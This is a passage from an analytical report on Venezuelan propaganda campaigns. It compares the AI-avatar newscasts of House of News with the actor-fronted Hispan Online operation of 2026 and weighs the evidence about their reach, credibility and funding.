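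British law gave actors little help. Mathilde Pavis, a legal consultant, told a UK Parliament committee in December 2024 that performers had no protection against unauthorised digital imitations. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) reported that Equity published an open letter on 30 November 2026, signed by Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and others, asking the government for "personality rights" to prevent such imitations.

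Such a right would help people whose faces are copied without permission. It would help Dewhirst less, because he had signed a licence and a court would still have to decide what it covered. Pavis also wanted Parliament to restrict unfair contract terms and stop performers from signing away any new right to their likeness. Those changes would address Dewhirst's problem more directly, but he would still have depended on a moderator in London to recognise that a script about Venezuelan beach holidays was propaganda.

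## Whether the videos had an effect, and what later campaigns show

Noah's tourism video had about 270,000 views on YouTube when Vice checked, and the video about the opposition had more than 100,000. Misbar put the total for the House of News videos at nearly 716,000, without explaining how it counted. If that total covers only the five videos on the channel, the other three averaged at most about 115,000 views each. If it also includes copies on Twitter and TikTok, the videos had fewer views on the channel itself.

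These view counts are weak evidence of what anybody believed. Some views came from paid advertisements, shown to people waiting to watch something else. YouTube generally counts a skippable advertisement as viewed after 30 seconds, whether or not anyone is paying attention. Nobody has published how many views came from advertising. Other people probably clicked because they had read that the presenters were fake.

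The online audience was at most 716,000 people, or about 4% of Venezuela's internet users, and that assumes every view came from a different person in the country. Television could have added many more, but the Financial Times and the other outlets that reported the broadcasts gave no audience figures. VTV's regular viewers also presumably included many government supporters, who needed less persuading.

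### Whether Venezuelans were likely to believe the videos

Nisos concluded that House of News "did not generate significant influence". It didn't explain how it measured influence, but the judgment is plausible for a channel that the press exposed within days and YouTube suspended within weeks. Nisos also had more reason to exaggerate the threat than to play it down, because it sells such investigations.

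Adrián González of Cazadores de Fake News and María Virginia Marín of ProBox were more worried. González told the Financial Times that Venezuela was "a desert of information where disinformation can thrive", and Marín thought the foreign-looking format could be very persuasive. Both knew the audience much better than an American intelligence firm did, but they explained why the videos could work without offering any measurement of their effect.

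Their argument is strongest for claims that viewers could not check for themselves. Venezuelans knew what food cost, and no newsreader could convince them otherwise. But they didn't know how much revenue a baseball tournament brought in, and those who couldn't afford to stay in a beach hotel didn't know how full the hotels were. Censorship doesn't necessarily make people credulous, though, because some respond to a shortage of trustworthy news by trusting very little of what they see.

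A survey could have helped show whether the videos had an effect by comparing the economic views of viewers with those of similar people who had not seen them. Without one, the best guess is that five short videos changed few minds. That guess is based on how small and brief the campaign was, not on direct evidence about its viewers.

### An experiment with human and AI presenters

Researchers have tested the narrower question of whether people believe a news report less when an avatar reads it. For *De lo real a lo ficticio*, Osorio-Andrade, Arango-Espinal and Arango-Pastrana (2024) recruited 150 business students at a university in south-western Colombia and randomly assigned 50 to each of three versions of a one-minute video. A real person presented one version, a realistic avatar another and an obviously fictional avatar the third. All three used the same script, which announced a fictitious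 portable scanner for skin diseases. The students then rated how credible, objective, true and trustworthy the news was on a five-point scale.

The human version scored 3.30 on average, the realistic avatar 2.85 and the fictional avatar 2.93. The 0.45-point gap between the human and the realistic avatar was statistically significant (p = 0.017), meaning a gap that large would be unlikely if the presenter made no difference. The size of the gap is much less certain, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.83 points.

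The human scored 0.37 points higher than the fictional avatar, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0585). Osorio-Andrade and colleagues take this to mean that an obviously artificial look does not necessarily reduce credibility. They suggest that the realistic avatar suffered from the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a figure that is almost human. The data hardly support this, because the two avatars' scores differed by only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance. It is simpler to conclude that the students believed both avatars somewhat less than the human.

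The result can't be applied directly to Venezuela. The students rated the realistic avatar only 2.3 out of 5 for realism, so many of them had evidently noticed that it was artificial. If most Venezuelans did not notice that the House of News presenters were artificial, as González believed, those presenters may have lost less credibility. Even in Colombia the loss was modest. The avatar was presenting a device that did not exist, and it still scored 2.85, just below the midpoint of the scale.

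The experiment also held the apparent source constant, while House of News depended on changing it. The realistic alternative to Noah was a Venezuelan presenter on VTV, not a human newsreader from the United States. An avatar could lose half a point for looking artificial but gain more for seeming foreign. To test this, researchers would have to show Venezuelans the same script read by a VTV host and by an apparently American presenter, with human and AI versions of each.

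The researchers submitted their article in November 2023, so their avatars were roughly the same generation as Noah. Newer avatars are harder to recognise, so an experiment with them might well find a smaller gap.

### Openly artificial presenters

A few weeks after the House of News videos, Maduro introduced an AI presenter called Sira on his television programme, *Con Maduro+*, where it then appeared often, according to Caracas Chronicles. Venezuela News, a propaganda site, later released two more, Venezia and Simón. Viewers could hardly mistake Sira for the foreign press, since Maduro had introduced it himself, but Caracas Chronicles says all three presenters still narrated fake reports about a country without a crisis.

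Nisos drew a similar contrast with Fedha, an AI presenter that the *Kuwait Times* unveiled in April 2023. Fedha also spoke English with subtitles in the local language, but the newspaper disclosed that Fedha was AI-generated and who had made it.

Venezuelan journalists later used AI presenters to protect themselves. After the presidential election of July 2024, which the authorities awarded to Maduro despite widespread evidence of fraud, the police arrested reporters as well as protesters. That August, the Latin American journalism organisation Connectas and a group of independent Venezuelan outlets launched Operación Retuit ("Operation Retweet"). In its videos, two avatars, La Chama ("the girl") and El Pana ("the mate"), read out news that the outlets had reported. The first video included a statement that neither presenter was real. No reporter had to appear on camera, so the authorities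 could not use the videos to identify reporters to arrest.

House of News and Operación Retuit both concealed the people who wrote their scripts. But Connectas put its name to Operación Retuit, so a viewer who doubted a story could check the organisation's record or complain to it. Nobody took public responsibility for House of News, although the channel's appeal depended on viewers believing that somebody did. ProBox also used an avatar, Boti, to introduce a report on disinformation.

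The deception in House of News was therefore mainly about the source, and the artificial face was an inexpensive way to carry it out. A ban on AI newsreaders, like the one Synthesia adopted in March 2023, would stop both La Chama and Noah, but not a fake newscast that used human actors.

### Hispan Online's actors and advertising

In its 2023 global report, Freedom House included Venezuela among at least 16 countries where people had used generative AI to sow doubt, smear opponents or influence public debate. It warned that the technology could supercharge disinformation campaigns. House of News is good evidence that somebody could make a fake newscast for very little money, but it gives little reason to think that such newscasts persuade anyone. The largest Venezuelan campaign of this type since then did not use AI presenters.

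That campaign began in February 2026, the month after the United States captured Maduro and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. Videos praising her government appeared as YouTube advertisements in Venezuela, presented as newscasts from outlets in Mexico, Colombia, Argentina and elsewhere. Cazadores de Fake News named the operation Hispan Online, after its busiest channel, and found that the newsreaders were more than 20 actors living in Argentina. Several had dubbing experience and could imitate the accent of the country a newscast supposedly came from, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Coordinated YouTube campaign aims to legitimize image of Venezuela's Delcy Rodríguez*.

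At least one of the performers says she did not know what she was making. In a public statement, Arena (2026), a journalist and actress in Buenos Aires, wrote that a company had hired her as a freelancer, mostly for institutional videos. It asked her to read fragments of sentences in different accents for what it called a programme pilot. She said somebody then edited the footage into pro-government news without her consent. She had reason to distance herself from the campaign, but the request for different accents fits what the investigators found. Her complaint resembles that of Dan Dewhirst, whose likeness Synthesia had licensed.

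In late March, Caracas Chronicles published the fullest count of the operation's output. The House of News average below uses Misbar's total and the five videos Vice found.

| | House of News, 2023 | Hispan Online, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube channels | 1 | 30 |
| Videos | 5 | At least 90 |
| Reported views | Nearly 716,000 | More than 47.5 million |
| Average views per video | About 143,000 | About 528,000 |
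| Presenters | AI avatars | More than 20 human actors |

Hispan Online had about 66 times as many views as House of News, mostly because it published 18 times as many videos. It had only 3.7 times as many views per video. Both campaigns ran on YouTube for roughly a month before most of their channels disappeared, which makes the comparison a little fairer.

The comparison is still rough. Misbar's total may cover several platforms, and Noah's video raises the average of such a small group. The average for Hispan Online also depends on when the videos were counted. LatAm Journalism Review reported 32 million views for just over 50 videos, or up to 640,000 each, and the average fell as investigators found more videos. The totals also count views rather than individual viewers. The later total is about 2.7 times the number of internet users in Venezuela in 2023, so if the advertisements ran mainly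 there, many people saw several.

Above all, the averages cannot show whether actors attract more viewers than avatars, because so much of the audience came from advertising. Many of Hispan Online's videos were unlisted, so they did not appear in YouTube's search or recommendations. People could reach them only through an advertisement, a link or a page that embedded them. The operators of House of News could presumably have bought a similar audience for Noah if they had spent enough money.

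### What AI saved

The low cost of AI may have decided whether House of News existed at all, particularly if one person was running it.

Avatars were cheaper and much better by 2026 than in 2023, but the operators of Hispan Online hired actors, which they could evidently afford. Nobody has explained why. They may have thought real people would be more convincing, as the Colombian experiment suggests, or wanted to avoid a supplier that checked their scripts. They perhaps underestimated the risk that actors would talk to journalists, and Arena offered to help those investigating the case.

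AI was probably more useful to Hispan Online for writing articles. It also had 30 websites, all built on the same model, which published 11,391 articles in a month, or about 380 a day. If one person could rewrite 20 short articles a day, the work would have needed about 19 people. The sites credited everything to the same three accounts, "administrador", "periodista 1" and "periodista 2".

The articles also point to automation. In mid-March, sites posing as Dominican, Mexican and Brazilian outlets ran nearly the same story about joint ventures between Venezuela's state oil company and American firms. Each version gave the same production figures and added a local angle, such as Caribbean fuel prices for Dominican readers. The Brazilian version left a Spanish word for barrels untranslated. Cazadores de Fake News thought a small team of human writers could not feasibly produce this output,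 and called it the first evidence that automation or generative AI was sustaining a campaign of this size aimed at Venezuelans. Its investigators also used generative AI to help build the tool that downloaded all the articles.

This is strong evidence of some kind of automation, but less clear evidence of generative AI. Ordinary machine translation could have produced the error in the Brazilian story, and a larger team than suspected could have done some of the rewriting.

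The websites attracted little traffic, and most of the social media accounts linked to them had almost no followers. Only 1,912 of the articles, about 17%, were about Venezuela. The rest may have been meant to make each site look like a genuine regional outlet, or may have served other campaigns. AI seems to have helped Hispan Online produce a great deal of text that hardly anyone read, while its actors reached millions through paid advertising. The comparison is imperfect because video is easier to promote than text, but it suggests that the main obstacle had become getting people to look, rather than producing the material.

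OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse its models typically combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Another OpenAI report describes a Russia-linked operation that had an elaborate website and a made-up index of national "sovereignty" but appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

### Who was behind the later campaigns

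Hispan Online got its audience through advertising, which also allowed investigators to trace part of its organisation. They searched Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public database of advertisers, and found that a Buenos Aires agency called F. G. Medios had paid for the ads. Google opened the database in late March 2023, shortly after YouTube suspended House of News, so nobody could use it to identify that channel's advertiser while the videos were running.

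Domain records for at least five of the websites listed QSocial or QSN Big Data as the registrant. Both names belong to a second Argentine company, a political communications firm. The Argentine newspaper *La Nación* reported that the firm also recorded the newscasts in its offices, according to Caracas Chronicles. The firm's director, Martín Buzzi, a former provincial governor, denied involvement. The investigators could not rule out that someone else had entered the firm's name in the records, but the newspaper's own sources make that less likely. In 2024, the firm also published a poll that backed the court ruling declaring Maduro the winner of the election.

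All of this concerns contractors, and in March Cazadores de Fake News still did not know who had commissioned or funded Hispan Online. Google's later disclosures did not settle the matter. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) reports that in March the company removed 40 YouTube channels "linked to Venezuela" that supported the country's government. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) adds another 43 in April. The March date fits the disappearance of most of Hispan Online's channels, but Google named no network, and a link to Venezuela is not necessarily a link to its government. In March, Google also removed 32 channels linked to Colombia that criticised the Venezuelan government, so the government's supporters were not the only people using such methods.

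Another campaign appeared in August 2026 to defend Alejandro Betancourt, a businessman whose oil company operates Venezuelan fields under concessions from the Rodríguez government. Caracas Chronicles' *The Digital Operation Defending a Venezuelan Oligarch* (2026) describes 75 fake accounts on X, 13 of which posed as Venezuelan news outlets. Most of the others dated from 2011 to 2015 and had posted very little, so the investigators think somebody bought them in bulk to make the network look established. The accounts also praised Rodríguez and attacked the opposition leader María Corina Machado.

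The investigators did not connect this campaign to Hispan Online and could not establish who had commissioned it. They reported no AI presenters in it. The fake outlets took a real Bloomberg article about Betancourt, kept the flattering parts and left out the American sanctions on one of his partners.
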